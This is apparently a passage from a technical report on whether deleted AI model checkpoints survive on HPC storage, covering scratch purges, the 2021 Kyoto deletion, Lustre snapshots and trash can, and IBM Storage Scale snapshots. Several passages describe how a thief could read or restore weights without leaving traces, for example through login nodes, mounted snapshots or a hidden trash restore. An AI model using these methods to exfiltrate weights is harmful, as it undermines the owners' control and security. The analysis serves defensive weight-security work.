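Listing a directory reads only the files' metadata, so it doesn't change their access times. Reading a file's contents normally does, so loading a checkpoint for an evaluation or calculating its checksum can restart the purge period. Reads by users other than the owner also count. If a colleague's script reads the checkpoint every month, a purge with a 60-day limit will never delete it.

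TACC makes an exception for its login nodes, the shared machines where users manage files and submit jobs. Reading a file on a login node does not update its access time, whereas reading it on a compute node does. TACC does this to distinguish routine file management, such as packing files with `tar` or copying them with `scp`, from use in a job. Otherwise, backing up a directory would keep all of it on scratch for another 10 days. Linux administrators can get this effect by mounting the file system with the `noatime` option on only some machines.

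Because of the exception, a thief can copy a checkpoint through a login node without changing its access time, so the owner can't tell from that time whether anyone has read the file.

Users can also renew files deliberately. The Unix command `touch` sets a file's access and modification times to the current time without reading the file, and a short script can do this for a whole directory every few weeks. Declerck mentioned users who did this at NERSC. Zhang and colleagues also describe the practice and note that it fills scratch with files that people keep but rarely use.

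TACC prohibits changing access times by any method to get around the purge. At Purdue, renaming a file or changing its permissions doesn't protect it. RCAC treats attempts to circumvent the purge as a violation of its rules, and may withdraw access from users who "touch" large numbers of files without really using them. These bans are probably hard to enforce from timestamps alone, because reading a file just to avoid the purge updates its access time in the same way as reading it for research.

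Users can also keep data past a purge by copying it. *Clearing out scratch space* (2018), by Dima, an administrator at Novosibirsk State University, describes a system that deleted each scratch directory after 90 days. Some users copied their data into a new directory every 90 days, which in effect gave them permanent storage. The system held two copies until the old directory expired.

### When purging stops

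A centre may suspend its purge during a technical problem. In late September 2020, Cori's scratch file system became unstable, and NERSC stopped purging to preserve users' files while it rebuilt the metadata. Hartman-Baker (2020), in *NERSC Cori Scratch File System Purging to Resume on Tuesday, November 24*, announced that purging would restart and asked users not to circumvent it. By then the file system was more than 80 percent full.

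Files on Cori normally became eligible for deletion 12 weeks after their last use. A checkpoint last used on 10 July would have become eligible on 2 October, but because purges were suspended, it stayed until at least 24 November, 137 days after its last use.

Purges can also lapse without a crisis. Virginia reactivated an established policy on 1 September 2024, starting with files that nobody had accessed since 3 June. NeSI described its purge as "re-activated" in November 2025 and planned the first deletions for 3 December. NERSC did not purge user data on Perlmutter until February 2024, seven months after it accepted the machine. A published purge policy is therefore weak evidence that a centre has deleted an old checkpoint.

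### How long scratch files last in practice

The most detailed measurements come from Oak Ridge's Spider II file system, which had a 90-day purge. *Scientific user behavior and data-sharing trends in a petascale file system* (Lim, Sim and colleagues, 2017) analyzed daily metadata snapshots over 500 days, covering 1,362 active users and 380 projects.

According to a summary in Silverton Consulting's *Scratch file use in HPC @ORNL, a statistical analysis* (2017), the median file age was 138 days and the maximum 214. In an average week, users left 76 percent of files untouched. The median is consistent with users returning to many of their files and so keeping them well beyond 90 days. The maximum is surprisingly low, since users could renew a file indefinitely, so these numbers may be averages over many files. They also describe files still on the system, whose full lifetimes would be longer.

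Zhang and colleagues used job records from Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer to simulate a weekly purge with a 90-day limit throughout 2016. They counted a miss whenever a job needed a file that the simulated purge had already deleted. The share of misses was usually around 5 percent, but it exceeded that on 138 days and reached almost 96 percent on the worst day. The exact figures are uncertain because the simulation inferred which files people needed from the commands in their job records. Still, the results suggest that researchers often want old files back, which gives them a good reason to renew files or keep spare copies.

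As a remedy, the paper proposes ranking users by their recent activity, such as the jobs they run and the papers they publish, and purging inactive users' files first. In the simulation, this reduced misses by an average of 37 percent for the most active users. Users would no longer be able to keep files just by touching them. But a busy AI team's old checkpoints would last longer than under a fixed limit, even if the team no longer needed them.

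### The Kyoto University loss

Automatic deletion can also destroy files that people still need. In December 2021, a faulty backup script at Kyoto University deleted about 34 million files from `/LARGE0`, a Lustre file system with live research data. The files totalled 77 TB, roughly the size of five and a half full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. According to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), the deletion ran for about 43 hours, starting on the evening of 14 December.

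The script came from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the supercomputer. The Stack's *HPE software update wipes 77TB from Japanese supercomputer* quotes the company's explanation. One step in the script used the Unix command `find` to delete log files more than 10 days old. HPE renamed a variable used in this step to make the script easier to read, then installed the new version while the old one was still running.

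Bash, the program running the script, reads a script piece by piece as it executes it, so it switched to the new version partway through. The new version's deletion step relied on a variable that the lines Bash had already run had never set, so `find` deleted old files in `/LARGE0` instead of old logs.

The affected files had not changed since 3 December, 11 days before the deletion began. This matches how `find` counts age in whole days, where "more than 10" means at least 11. A second check of each file's age, like NERSC's, would not have prevented the loss, because the script was searching the wrong place and the files there were old enough to delete.

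The deletion affected 14 research groups, and the university could not restore the files of four of them from backup. RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* reports that about 28 TB and 25 million files were unrecoverable, more than a third of the data and nearly three quarters of the files. It also reports the loss of 8 TB of "actual research data" but does not make clear how this relates to the larger figure. HPE accepted full responsibility.

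The backup failed to protect these files because it was a mirror that periodically synchronized `/LARGE0` with a second file system, `/LARGE1`, and removed from the second whatever had disappeared from the first. According to the university's statement, translated in Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data Because Of Hewlett Packard Japan* (2021), files were unrecoverable wherever the backup had run after the deletion. The remaining 49 TB presumably survived because the mirror had not yet synchronized those deletions.

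Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* announced that backups would restart in stages from 31 January 2022, with the faulty step replaced by one that deletes nothing. The mirror now also keeps files for about a week after a backup finds them missing, if there is enough space. Because backups are weekly, a checkpoint that its owner deletes on purpose can remain on the mirror for about two weeks.

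## Lustre snapshots on ZFS

A snapshot preserves the whole file system as it was at one moment, and is stored on the same drives. It does a similar job to Kyoto University's mirror, which keeps deleted files for a while on a second file system. With a snapshot, users can recover files they deleted by mistake, and administrators can undo a failed upgrade. The snapshot also preserves every checkpoint that existed at that moment, including those their owners later delete on purpose.

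Each Lustre server stores data on its drives through a local file system, called the back end. This is either ZFS or ldiskfs, a modified version of Linux's ext4. Lustre's standard snapshots depend on ZFS's copy-on-write.

### Copy-on-write

ZFS doesn't overwrite data in place. It arranges a file system as a tree of blocks, in which the lowest blocks contain the files' data and each block above them contains the addresses of the blocks below. When a program changes part of a file, ZFS does the following:

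1. It writes the new data to an empty block.
2. It writes new versions of the blocks above, all the way up to the root, so that they lead to the new data.
3. It switches to the new root and frees the old blocks, unless something still refers to them.

ZFS takes a snapshot by keeping the old root, without copying any data. A new snapshot therefore takes up almost no space, and it shares every block with the current file system until somebody changes or deletes a file. According to Oracle's ZFS documentation, snapshots use the same storage pool as the files themselves and survive a reboot.

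When a checkpoint is deleted, ZFS writes a new block tree without that file. ZFS records when it wrote each block, and before freeing a block it compares that time with the time of the latest snapshot. If the snapshot is newer, ZFS keeps the block because the snapshot includes it. According to Lustre's operations manual, the space used by a deleted or overwritten file therefore becomes available only after every snapshot that refers to the file is deleted.

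Suppose a job saves a 14 TB checkpoint on Monday, an administrator's script takes a snapshot every night, and the user deletes the checkpoint on Thursday. The snapshots from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday nights all refer to the same 14 TB of blocks, so deleting any two of them frees none of that space.

As on flash drives, overwriting the checkpoint before deleting it doesn't erase the original data, because ZFS writes the new data to different blocks and the snapshots keep the old ones.

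### How an administrator creates a snapshot

The command is `lctl snapshot_create`, and an administrator runs it on the management server, the machine that holds the file system's configuration. Since each checkpoint is spread over a metadata target and many storage targets, the snapshots of all these targets have to match. Fan and Zhang (2016), who presented the feature for Intel, describe a "write barrier" that pauses changes while the servers take them:

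1. The management server tells every metadata target to block changes from users' nodes and send out any requests it still has waiting.
2. Once all the metadata targets have confirmed this, each one commits its outstanding changes to disk.
3. The management server logs in to the other servers and has ZFS take a snapshot of every metadata and storage target.
4. It lifts the barrier, and users' jobs continue.

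The software also gives the set of snapshots a new file system name and its own copy of the configuration. Lustre then treats the set as a separate, read-only file system.

On a small test system, creating a snapshot took 21 to 33 seconds with the barrier and no more than 2 seconds without it. The barrier applies only to metadata targets, so a job that already has a checkpoint file open can probably keep writing to it. The snapshot may contain an incomplete checkpoint, which could still include much of the model.

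Administrators can skip the barrier, at the risk of small inconsistencies. The Lustre Wiki's design page, *Lustre Snapshots*, gives the example of a user deleting a file between the metadata snapshot and the storage snapshots. The file's name then appears in the snapshot, but opening it produces an error. If the storage snapshots were taken first, the snapshot would contain the file's data without its name, and only an administrator could find the data.

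The manual lets each site decide when to create and remove snapshots. The creation command has an option that limits how long the barrier lasts, but none that sets an expiry date for the snapshot. Sites that take snapshots on a regular schedule therefore need a script to delete old ones. An extra snapshot taken by hand before an upgrade may stay until somebody notices it.

### A worked example

A training run might save a 14 TB checkpoint every 8 hours and keep only the last three. The file system might take a snapshot once a day and keep each for 30 days.

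Each checkpoint stays in the user's directory for 24 hours, so exactly one daily snapshot catches it. Every snapshot contains three checkpoints that no other snapshot has:

30 snapshots × 3 checkpoints × 14 TB = 1,260 TB, or 1.26 PB

The user sees three checkpoints totalling 42 TB. Just after a new snapshot, the snapshots hold 90 checkpoints, including those three. By the time the next snapshot is due, the user has deleted all 90 and has three newer ones, so the file system stores 93. A deleted checkpoint remains in the snapshots for another 29 to 30 days, depending on how soon after the latest snapshot the user deleted it.

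If the run saves every 4 hours instead, each checkpoint stays for only 12 hours and the daily snapshot misses half of them:

| | Saving every 8 hours | Saving every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the user's directory | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Checkpoints saved in 30 days | 90 | 180 |
| Share in a snapshot | All | Half |
| Checkpoints in the 30 snapshots | 90 | 90 |
| Space they take up | 1.26 PB | 1.26 PB |

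With a snapshot at 1 a.m. and the first save at midnight, the run that saves every 4 hours would always lose its checkpoints from 4 a.m., 8 a.m. and noon. The snapshot would keep those from 4 p.m., 8 p.m. and midnight for a month.

Saving checkpoints more often doesn't increase the number held in snapshots, because each snapshot still captures three. The run in Lockwood's survey that saved about 11 TB every 40 minutes made 36 checkpoints a day. If its owners had kept the last three under this snapshot schedule, only one checkpoint in 12 would have survived, but the snapshots would still have held 90, or about 990 TB. A team could leave fewer copies by keeping fewer checkpoints at a time, and keeping only the latest would cut the number in the snapshots to 30.

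A user's quota may not show that snapshots still hold deleted files. ORNL's *Backup & Storage* says that the quota for ZFS home directories on an experimental cluster at Oak Ridge covers a user's own files but not the space that snapshots need. Lustre's quotas on ZFS probably work the same way, since they rely on ZFS's count of each user's current files. The best clue is that deleting many terabytes doesn't increase the file system's free space, though on a busy system other users' files can easily hide this.

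### Who can mount and read a snapshot

On many ZFS file servers, users can open snapshots through a hidden `.zfs` directory, but on Lustre an administrator must first mount the snapshot on the servers with `lctl snapshot_mount` and then mount it read-only on individual client machines. The Lustre Wiki gives the example of a `/scratch-yesterday` directory next to the usual `/scratch`. The developers expected sites to mount snapshots on login nodes, not compute nodes, so that users could restore their own files.

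If the administrator never mounts the snapshot, ordinary users can't read it or see that it exists. Creating it adds nothing to their directories, and the command logs the event in `/var/log/lsnapshot.log` on the management server, where they normally have no account. Even a mounted snapshot may be hard to recognize, because Lustre limits file system names to eight characters, so the internal name can't include a full date.

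A mounted snapshot applies the Unix permissions and access control lists that were in place when the administrator created it, and the owner of a checkpoint can't tighten them afterwards. If a team made a checkpoint readable by everyone for one afternoon and a snapshot was taken that afternoon, the copy in the snapshot stays readable by everyone. Group membership is still checked as it stands now, so a researcher who joins a project today can read last month's deleted checkpoints if the project's group had permission to read them.

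Some people can get around these permissions:

- **Administrators of the storage servers** can mount any snapshot and read the files in it.
- **Anyone who takes over the management server** gains similar power, because the snapshot commands require it to log in to every other server without a password.
- **Anyone with root access to a client machine** may be able to attach a snapshot that the servers have already mounted and pose as a file's owner, as on any Lustre file system with default settings. According to the manual, the "root squash" setting, which takes away root's special rights, doesn't protect other users' files.

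The owner would find it hard to detect someone reading a checkpoint from a mounted snapshot. Lustre keeps the snapshot read-only, so reading the checkpoint doesn't update its access time. Lustre can also log file accesses on the metadata target, but it probably can't do so for a snapshot, because Fan and Zhang say that Lustre keeps snapshots read-only partly by refusing all new transactions.

### Deleting a checkpoint from snapshots

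Neither users nor administrators can delete a single file from a snapshot. Administrators can only destroy the whole snapshot with `lctl snapshot_destroy`. Each Lustre snapshot covers the entire file system, so removing the 90 checkpoints in the example before they expire would mean destroying all 30 snapshots. A centre might reasonably refuse to do this, because other users could no longer recover their files from the past month.

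Some centres remove snapshots on request. UC San Diego's *ZFS Snapshots on TSCC* describes the procedure for the university's ZFS home directories. The user deletes as many files as possible, then asks for the snapshots to be removed. The administrators take a new snapshot and destroy the older ones that still refer to the deleted files. They need the new one because their backup software copies only the differences between snapshots, and without any snapshot it would have to copy everything again, which can take days. Any checkpoint that the user forgets to delete before the request ends up in the new snapshot.

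A request can also fail because of a "hold", a mark that protects a ZFS snapshot from deletion. According to Oracle, an administrator has to release the hold before destroying the snapshot. Backup software may also have copied the snapshot to another server, as happens at San Diego and Oak Ridge, so someone has to remove that copy too. As after any deletion, the old data may still stay on the drives for a while.

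Encryption gives users more control, provided they set it up before saving the first checkpoint. Since version 2.14, Lustre can encrypt files on the client machine, and the servers never receive the key. A snapshot of an encrypted checkpoint contains only encrypted data, so destroying every copy of the key makes it unreadable in all snapshots at once. There are two traps:

- Moving an existing checkpoint into an encrypted directory makes an encrypted copy and deletes the original. Any earlier snapshot still has the unencrypted original.
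- The usual tool, fscrypt, stores the encryption key in a directory on the Lustre file system, locked with the user's passphrase. Snapshots include that directory. Changing the passphrase or deleting the locked key therefore doesn't affect older snapshots, where the old passphrase would presumably still work.

### Why many Lustre systems lack this feature

According to the manual, Lustre snapshots require ZFS on every target. In a March 2026 survey by OpenSFS (2026), the organization that coordinates community work on Lustre, 30 percent of 47 respondents used ZFS, 64 percent ldiskfs and 6 percent both. Most respondents were long-time users, and the survey counted organizations, not storage capacity, so these figures are only a rough guide to how widely ZFS is used.

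A Lustre system with ZFS storage targets may not have the ZFS metadata target that snapshots also require. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) lists ZFS storage targets on its Lustre systems for the sPHENIX, STAR/EIC and PHENIX physics experiments, but mentions a ZFS metadata target only for PHENIX. If the other two use ldiskfs for their metadata, the standard snapshot commands won't work on them.

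Speed is a major reason to choose ldiskfs. *ldiskfs Snapshots* (Dilger, 2022) estimates from tests of small random reads on flash that a ZFS system would need 2 to 15 times as much storage hardware to match ldiskfs's speed. But taking snapshots of ldiskfs is harder. According to the Lustre Wiki, using Linux's volume manager for this is impractical with more than one snapshot, because the system would have to copy a block for each existing snapshot before overwriting it.

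DDN, a storage vendor that employs many of Lustre's developers, built snapshots into its own version of ldiskfs, using the same `lctl` commands as on ZFS. Each snapshot is a file inside the target that looks like a complete image of the file system but starts out almost empty. When a user changes metadata, ldiskfs first copies the old block into the snapshot file. File data are much larger, so ldiskfs reassigns the old blocks to the snapshot instead of copying them. If an administrator removes a snapshot from the middle of a series, ldiskfs moves its blocks to the next older one. Deleted checkpoints therefore survive in much the same way as on ZFS.

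MeluXina, Luxembourg's national supercomputer, is one site that bought this feature. According to de Rooy (2024), an engineer there, the contract required snapshots on the 12 PiB Lustre system for projects and home directories, with at least a week's worth available at any time. The site accepted the installation in July 2022, after delays and many months of joint testing. The wish list still included easy access for users and snapshots of only part of the file system. If MeluXina keeps seven daily snapshots, the run in the example would leave 21 checkpoints in them, or 294 TB.

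In testing, `lctl snapshot_destroy` took several minutes, so DDN made it return within seconds and free the blocks in the background. Administrators can slow or pause this work. In one round of tests, the background deletion didn't start if the underlying device had certain errors. Administrators who need to confirm that the data are gone should therefore run the new command `lctl snapshot_stat`, which reports how much is still waiting for deletion.

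The free community version of Lustre doesn't include DDN's work. In *Community Release Update*, Jones (2026) named ldiskfs snapshots as one of the two features that survey respondents most often missed, but did not list them among the main features for versions 2.18 and 2.19. IBM's Storage Scale has had its own snapshots for years, and sites that use it face similar questions.

### Snapshot schedules in practice

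The University of Cantabria in Spain takes snapshots of Lustre itself. SCI-UC's *Data Storage*, from the university's computing service, describes daily snapshots of personal work space and shared group data. The service deletes them after 10 days. Users can't open the snapshots, so to recover a file they have to e-mail the administrators its path and an approximate date. The page doesn't specify Lustre's back-end file system.

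Each user there has a quota of 10 TB, which is too little for a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model but plenty for smaller models. If a run saved a 105 GB checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model every 8 hours and kept only the last three, its directory would hold 315 GB and the snapshots would hold 30 checkpoints, or 3.15 TB.

Most published ZFS snapshot schedules are for home directories on ordinary file servers, not Lustre. Examples are the San Diego and Oak Ridge schedules and those in Argonne National Laboratory's *How do I recover files that I’ve deleted?* and the University of Delaware's *ZFS Snapshots*.

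| Site | Storage | Schedule | Who can retrieve a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-UC | Lustre | Daily, for 10 days | Administrators |
| UC San Diego | ZFS home directories | Daily, for about 30 days | Administrators, because of a ZFS bug |
| Argonne National Laboratory | ZFS home directories | Nightly for a week, weekly for a month, monthly for up to a year | The user |
| ORNL | ZFS home directories | Hourly for 48 hours, then one per day for 30 days and one per 30 days for 180 days | The user |
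| University of Delaware | ZFS home directories | Twice a day, with weekly, monthly and eventually yearly ones kept longer | The user |

Home directories are usually too small for large checkpoints, but they can hold finished weights. Oak Ridge's starting quota of 512 GB is enough for the 2-byte weights of a model with about 250 billion parameters. If a researcher puts such a file in a home directory set up like Argonne's and deletes it a few days later, a monthly snapshot may capture it by chance and keep it for most of a year. Argonne's example listing from late October 2019 includes a snapshot from 24 November 2018.

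A snapshot schedule that thins out over time keeps fewer checkpoints but older ones. If a centre applied Argonne's schedule to the 8-hour run, it would have about 23 snapshots holding at most 69 checkpoints in total, or 966 TB. Delaware also keeps fewer snapshots as users approach their quotas, so those who store the most have the shortest history.

Many large Lustre systems have no snapshots. The German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) doesn't provide them for the work or scratch areas of its 130 PB Lustre system, according to its *File Systems*. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) offers them only for home directories, according to its own *File Systems*. Both centres keep snapshots of home directories for a week, on storage that doesn't use Lustre.

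Snapshots suit scratch space poorly because a centre that purges old files to relieve a full file system gets no space back until the snapshots expire. In the example, the snapshots of a single training run would take up more than 9 percent of a file system the size of MeluXina's. A checkpoint on scratch is therefore less likely to survive in a snapshot than one in project or home storage.

A storage area's name can be misleading, though. TUM's *Storage* describes a small cluster at the Technical University of Munich that uses ordinary network storage instead of Lustre. It directs users to put model checkpoints in an area called `nobackup`, which the cluster leaves out of its off-site backups but still snapshots daily.

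## The Lustre trash can

Lustre's developers are building a trash can like the one on a desktop computer. Where it is switched on, `rm` moves a file to a hidden directory, and the owner can get it back until somebody empties the trash or the system clears it. The trash can catches nearly every checkpoint when it is deleted, including those created and deleted between the administrator's snapshots, which the snapshots miss.

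Qian, Drokin and Dilger (2025), in *Lustre Trash Can Undelete (TCU)*, give the developers' reasons for a trash can. Users type the wrong file name after `rm -rf`, scripts contain errors, and some people delete files maliciously. With a trash can, users could restore their files without asking an administrator, even files newer than the last backup. At Kyoto University, a trash can would probably have saved most of the deleted files if the file system had had enough free space and staff had noticed the deletion in time.

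Someone who needs to destroy model weights can no longer do so with the usual delete command, because the Lustre trash can removes the checkpoint from its directory but keeps all of its data on the drives.

### Release status

Version 2.18 appears not to be out as of early December 2026, and it will probably lack the trash can when it is released. In April, Jones listed the trash can among the planned features, with a feature freeze at the end of May and a release in the fourth quarter. The freeze slipped, and OpenSFS's *LWG Minutes 2026-07-23* (2026) still describe it as approaching. In August, according to OpenSFS's *LWG Minutes 2026-08-20* (2026), the working group expected the trash can to miss the release and aimed to finish the feature by the end of September.

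DDN, whose staff develop the trash can, might offer it to its own customers sooner, as it did with snapshots on ldiskfs. Other sites may take years to adopt it. In the 2026 survey that Jones presented, the most common Lustre version in production was still 2.15, first released in June 2022. A checkpoint deleted from a Lustre system in 2026 therefore almost certainly didn't go into a trash can.

The most recent detailed descriptions are from two talks that the Lustre Wiki's *LUG 2026 Agenda* (2026) dates to 28 April 2026, one by Dilger and one by Buisson, in *In The Works*. Together with the 2025 slides and the design document, they give a rough idea of which parts exist:

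| Part | Latest known state |
|---|---|
| Moving deleted files to the trash, listing and restoring them | Core feature with working commands in the 2025 slides |
| Adjusting quotas and free space | Core feature in the 2025 slides |
| Clearing the trash automatically | Future work in 2025; a tool named `ltrash_purge` in April 2026 |
| Letting users exempt files and directories | Available according to the 2025 slides; unfinished in April 2026 |
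| Saving data that a program truncates | Planned in 2025 |
| Limiting how many versions of one file the trash keeps | Planned in 2025 |
| Ignoring files that existed only briefly | Suggestion in the design document |

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a user named Ana has a 14 TB checkpoint in a single file, `/scratch/run7/step_4000.pt`, and deletes it with `rm`. According to Qian and colleagues, the metadata server then does the following:

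1. It checks whether the file has another name. If it does, the server removes only the name Ana gave, and the trash can plays no part. Otherwise this is the last unlink, and the server continues.
2. It looks for Ana's own folder in a hidden directory such as `.lustre/trash/MDT0001`, and creates the folder if this is her first deletion. `MDT0001` is the metadata target that holds the file's record.
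3. Inside her folder, it finds or creates a subdirectory that stands for `run7`. The name of this subdirectory is Lustre's internal identifier for `run7`.
4. It moves the file's record there. This is only a rename, so the data objects on the storage servers stay where they are.
5. It changes the file's user, group and project to special trash identities and updates the quotas.
6. It saves the original user, group and project in an attribute of the file named `trusted.unrm`, along with the time of deletion.
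7. It sets a flag on the file so that scanning tools can recognize it as deleted.

Ana can see the file by listing `/scratch/run7/.Trash`. Every directory with deleted files has a virtual `.Trash`, but normal listings don't show it, so she has to know the name. The command `lfs trash unrm` puts the file back, restores its original ownership and counts it toward her quota again.

If a user deletes a whole directory such as `run7` with `rm -r`, the server rebuilds it in the trash under `/scratch/.Trash/run7`. A checkpoint may consist of thousands of files, so keeping them together makes it much easier to restore, both for the user and for a thief who got into the account.

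Because the metadata server does all this, the trash can works for every kind of deletion and needs no new software on the compute nodes. It would catch the old checkpoints that a training program removes automatically, and presumably also the files that a centre's purge deletes. It also catches files that a program replaces. For example, some programs write a new checkpoint under a temporary name and then rename it to `latest.pt`, which sends the previous `latest.pt` to the trash. When several deleted files have the same name, sites can keep only the oldest, only the newest, or all of them with a time added to each name.

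If someone deletes a file that a program still has open, the file also moves to the trash immediately, but nobody can destroy it until the last program closes it. The design document on the Lustre Wiki mentions a proposal to record which job deleted each file, so that administrators could trace a rogue script.

### Quotas and free space

By default, Lustre counts trashed files under the trash identities rather than against their owner's quota, because users would be confused if they deleted files and their quota usage stayed the same. It also counts the space that the trash occupies as free in the output of `df`, the standard command for checking free space.

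Take a file system of 1,000 TB with 600 TB of current files and 150 TB in the trash:

| Command | Free space it reports |
|---|---|
| `df` or `lfs df` | 400 TB |
| `lfs df --trash` | 250 TB |

The second figure is correct. An administrator can see how much is in the trash by running `lfs quota` with the ID of the trash user, group or project. In this example, the command would show 150 TB. With the default settings, that total covers everyone's deleted files, so an administrator can't use it to confirm that a particular checkpoint is gone.

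Free space that fails to rise after a large deletion can reveal a snapshot. These corrections remove that clue for the trash can, because the quota and `df` change just as they would if Lustre had destroyed the data.

Administrators can set the trash to keep each file's original identities, so that files still count against their owner's quota until the owner empties the trash. Qian and colleagues intend this setting for sites where users get around their quotas by rotating files through the trash. It would also suit a team that wants to keep track of its old weights, because the team's usage would fall only once the weights were permanently deleted.

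### How long files stay

The Lustre Wiki's design document proposes that the system delete each trashed file after a set period, such as 7 days. It would also delete trashed files when a storage target gets too full, for instance beyond 80 percent on hard disks or 90 percent on flash. Buisson and Dilger both give 7 days and 80 percent as examples, and each site can choose its own values.

Seven days is therefore not a guaranteed minimum or maximum. On a busy file system, a checkpoint may be permanently removed from the trash within hours. The design document describes two customers sharing a system, one of whom writes and deletes so many terabytes that files the other deleted an hour ago have already expired. A more elaborate cleaner that treats customers fairly is outside the scope of the first version.

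Whether a deleted checkpoint can stay in the trash too long depends on how the trash is cleaned. The designers wanted cleaning to run automatically inside the metadata server, which already checks every five seconds how full the storage targets are. They argued against relying on a separate program because an administrator might never start it or it might lose its connection. In September 2025, automatic cleaning was still future work, and the developers were considering a simple emergency cleaner in the server and a separate program for more detailed rules. Buisson's `ltrash_purge` has adjustable limits for age and fullness. If cleaning by age turns out to depend on this tool, a site with plenty of free space that forgets to run it could keep deleted checkpoints indefinitely.

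Unlike the amount of data in snapshots, the amount in the trash grows with the number of checkpoints a run deletes. The table assumes that each run keeps its last three checkpoints, that the trash holds files for 7 days and that the file system never gets too full:

| Run | Deleted checkpoints in the trash | Space they take up | Checkpoints in seven daily snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 TB every 8 hours | 21 | 294 TB | 21 |
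| 14 TB every 4 hours | 42 | 588 TB | 21 |
| 11 TB every 40 minutes | 252 | 2.8 PB | 21 |

The last row uses the checkpoint size and interval of the 800-billion-parameter run in Lockwood's survey. The run's deleted checkpoints would fill about a fifth of a file system the size of MeluXina's. A site that trains large models would therefore probably reach the fullness limit before the age limit, or turn off the trash can for checkpoints.

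The design document suggests that the trash could ignore short-lived files by setting a minimum age, perhaps 65 minutes. A run that keeps its last three checkpoints deletes each one after three intervals, so its checkpoints would bypass the trash if it saved more often than about every 22 minutes. The median interval in Lockwood's larger sample was 10 minutes. The rule would therefore keep many runs from filling the trash, but a run's last checkpoints would usually still go there because people keep them longer before deleting them.

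### Deleting a checkpoint for good

The simplest way is to delete the file a second time, from the trash, which does what a single `rm` does today. Ana can run `rm /scratch/run7/.Trash/step_4000.pt`, or use `lfs trash clean` to empty the trash for a directory. That command can also clear all trashed files that belong to one user or are older than a given age.

Users can avoid the second deletion by setting a flag with `chattr +d`, which makes Lustre destroy a file or directory at the last unlink instead of moving it to the trash. Qian and colleagues recommend the flag for temporary files and for sensitive ones that nobody should recover. On ordinary Linux file systems, the same flag makes the backup program `dump` skip a file. A team could set the flag on its checkpoint directory before training starts, but would have to test whether new files there bypass the trash. In April 2026, administrators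 could already switch the trash can on or off for the whole system, but Buisson still listed users' control over directories and files as "TODO".

Two other operations bypass the trash because they change a file without removing its name:

- **Truncation** cuts a file to zero length. If Ana truncates her checkpoint before deleting it, only an empty file goes to the trash.
- **Overwriting** replaces the contents in place. The trash can doesn't save the earlier contents, though old blocks may survive on flash drives and ZFS.

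Lustre's developers plan to save truncated data as well, by giving the file new, empty data objects and moving the old ones to the trash. At present, an attacker who wants to destroy a team's work can truncate the files and leave nothing to restore. Ordinary programs also truncate files by accident, for example when a user copies one file over another. After the change, Ana would have to empty the trash after truncating a file too, unless she had marked it with the flag.

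### Who can read a trashed checkpoint

The sources disagree on whether anyone can read a file while it is in the trash. In the Lustre Wiki's design document, the requirements bar all users and applications from reading such a file, so that programs don't keep using it, but a later passage allows users to open deleted files in read-only mode. The 2025 slides by Qian and colleagues also describe read-only access. The two talks given on the same day in April 2026 didn't settle the matter, since Dilger's slides rule out writing to trashed files and Buisson's rule out reading them.

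A ban on reading files in the trash would only slightly hinder a thief using Ana's account, who could restore the checkpoint and then read it. The thief could use `lfs trash mv` to restore it to a different directory, where Ana is less likely to notice it. Restoring does leave traces, because the file disappears from the trash and Ana's quota usage rises by 14 TB, which may exceed her limit. With read-only access to the trash, the thief could copy the file and leave the original there.

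By default, only the owner of a trash folder can open it, so colleagues who could read the checkpoint in `run7` can't read it in the trash, though they can still read it in a mounted snapshot. A site can instead choose a "plain" layout without separate folders for each user. A checkpoint that everyone could read might then stay readable to everyone in the trash, because Lustre applies the file's original owner and access list there.

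None of this stops an administrator or, with Lustre's default settings, someone who controls a client machine and poses as Ana. A file that Lustre encrypted stays encrypted in the trash, so destroying its key makes the trashed copy unreadable, as it does for snapshots.

### Backups and snapshots of the trash

Most backup programs read a file system through its directories and don't find `.Trash`, so they don't copy its contents. But according to the Lustre Wiki's design document, a restored directory may have a new internal identifier, so a backup program may treat it as new and copy it again.

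Some administrators also back up the metadata server's entire storage device. The backup includes the trash directory and its files' records, including their names, original owners and deletion times. It normally doesn't include the weights, which are on the storage servers. Somebody who obtained the backup could learn which checkpoints a team had deleted and where their data objects had been, even after the team emptied the trash. This would help most in reassembling a checkpoint from blocks that hadn't yet been overwritten.

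Snapshots are a bigger problem because they cover the storage targets too. A checkpoint in the trash is still part of the file system, so a snapshot taken then should include it. If daily snapshots last 30 days and the trash holds files for 7, a deleted checkpoint could survive for 36 to 37 days.

Using the trash can with snapshots also keeps some checkpoints longer than either would alone. In the earlier example, a run saved 14 TB every 4 hours, and daily snapshots missed half of the checkpoints and held 90. If each checkpoint spends a week in the trash, every daily snapshot taken that week will include it. The file system would then hold about 220 deleted checkpoints, or roughly 3.1 PB. To keep a checkpoint out of further snapshots, its owner has to remove it from the trash before the next one.

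## IBM Storage Scale snapshots and encryption keys

Storage Scale, IBM's parallel file system, was formerly called GPFS and then Spectrum Scale. Users can often open its snapshots without an administrator's help, which they can't do on Lustre, and a snapshot can cover a single team's directory instead of the whole file system. Storage Scale can also encrypt each file with its own key, so administrators can make deleted weights unreadable by destroying a key, but IBM tells them to delete the affected snapshots before they do.

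### Global and fileset snapshots

A global snapshot covers the whole file system, while a fileset snapshot covers one fileset, a subtree that administrators manage separately. Only an independent fileset, which has its own table of file records, can have its own snapshots. According to IBM's *Fileset-level snapshots*, its snapshots also include any dependent filesets that share the table. If two teams have dependent filesets under the same independent fileset, a snapshot taken for one team also captures the other's checkpoints.

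As on ZFS, a new snapshot copies no data and shares its blocks with the current files. In the sample output in IBM's *mmcrsnapshot command*, Storage Scale writes outstanding data to disk, pauses all file system operations and then creates the snapshot.

| | Global snapshot | Fileset snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All filesets | One independent fileset and the dependent ones that share its table |
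| Default location | `.snapshots` in the file system's top directory | `.snapshots` in the fileset's top directory |
| Who can create or delete it | Root | Root or the fileset's owner |

Ordinary listings omit `.snapshots` because its name starts with a dot, but a user who knows the name can open it and copy files out. The snapshot keeps the files' old permissions, as a Lustre snapshot does.

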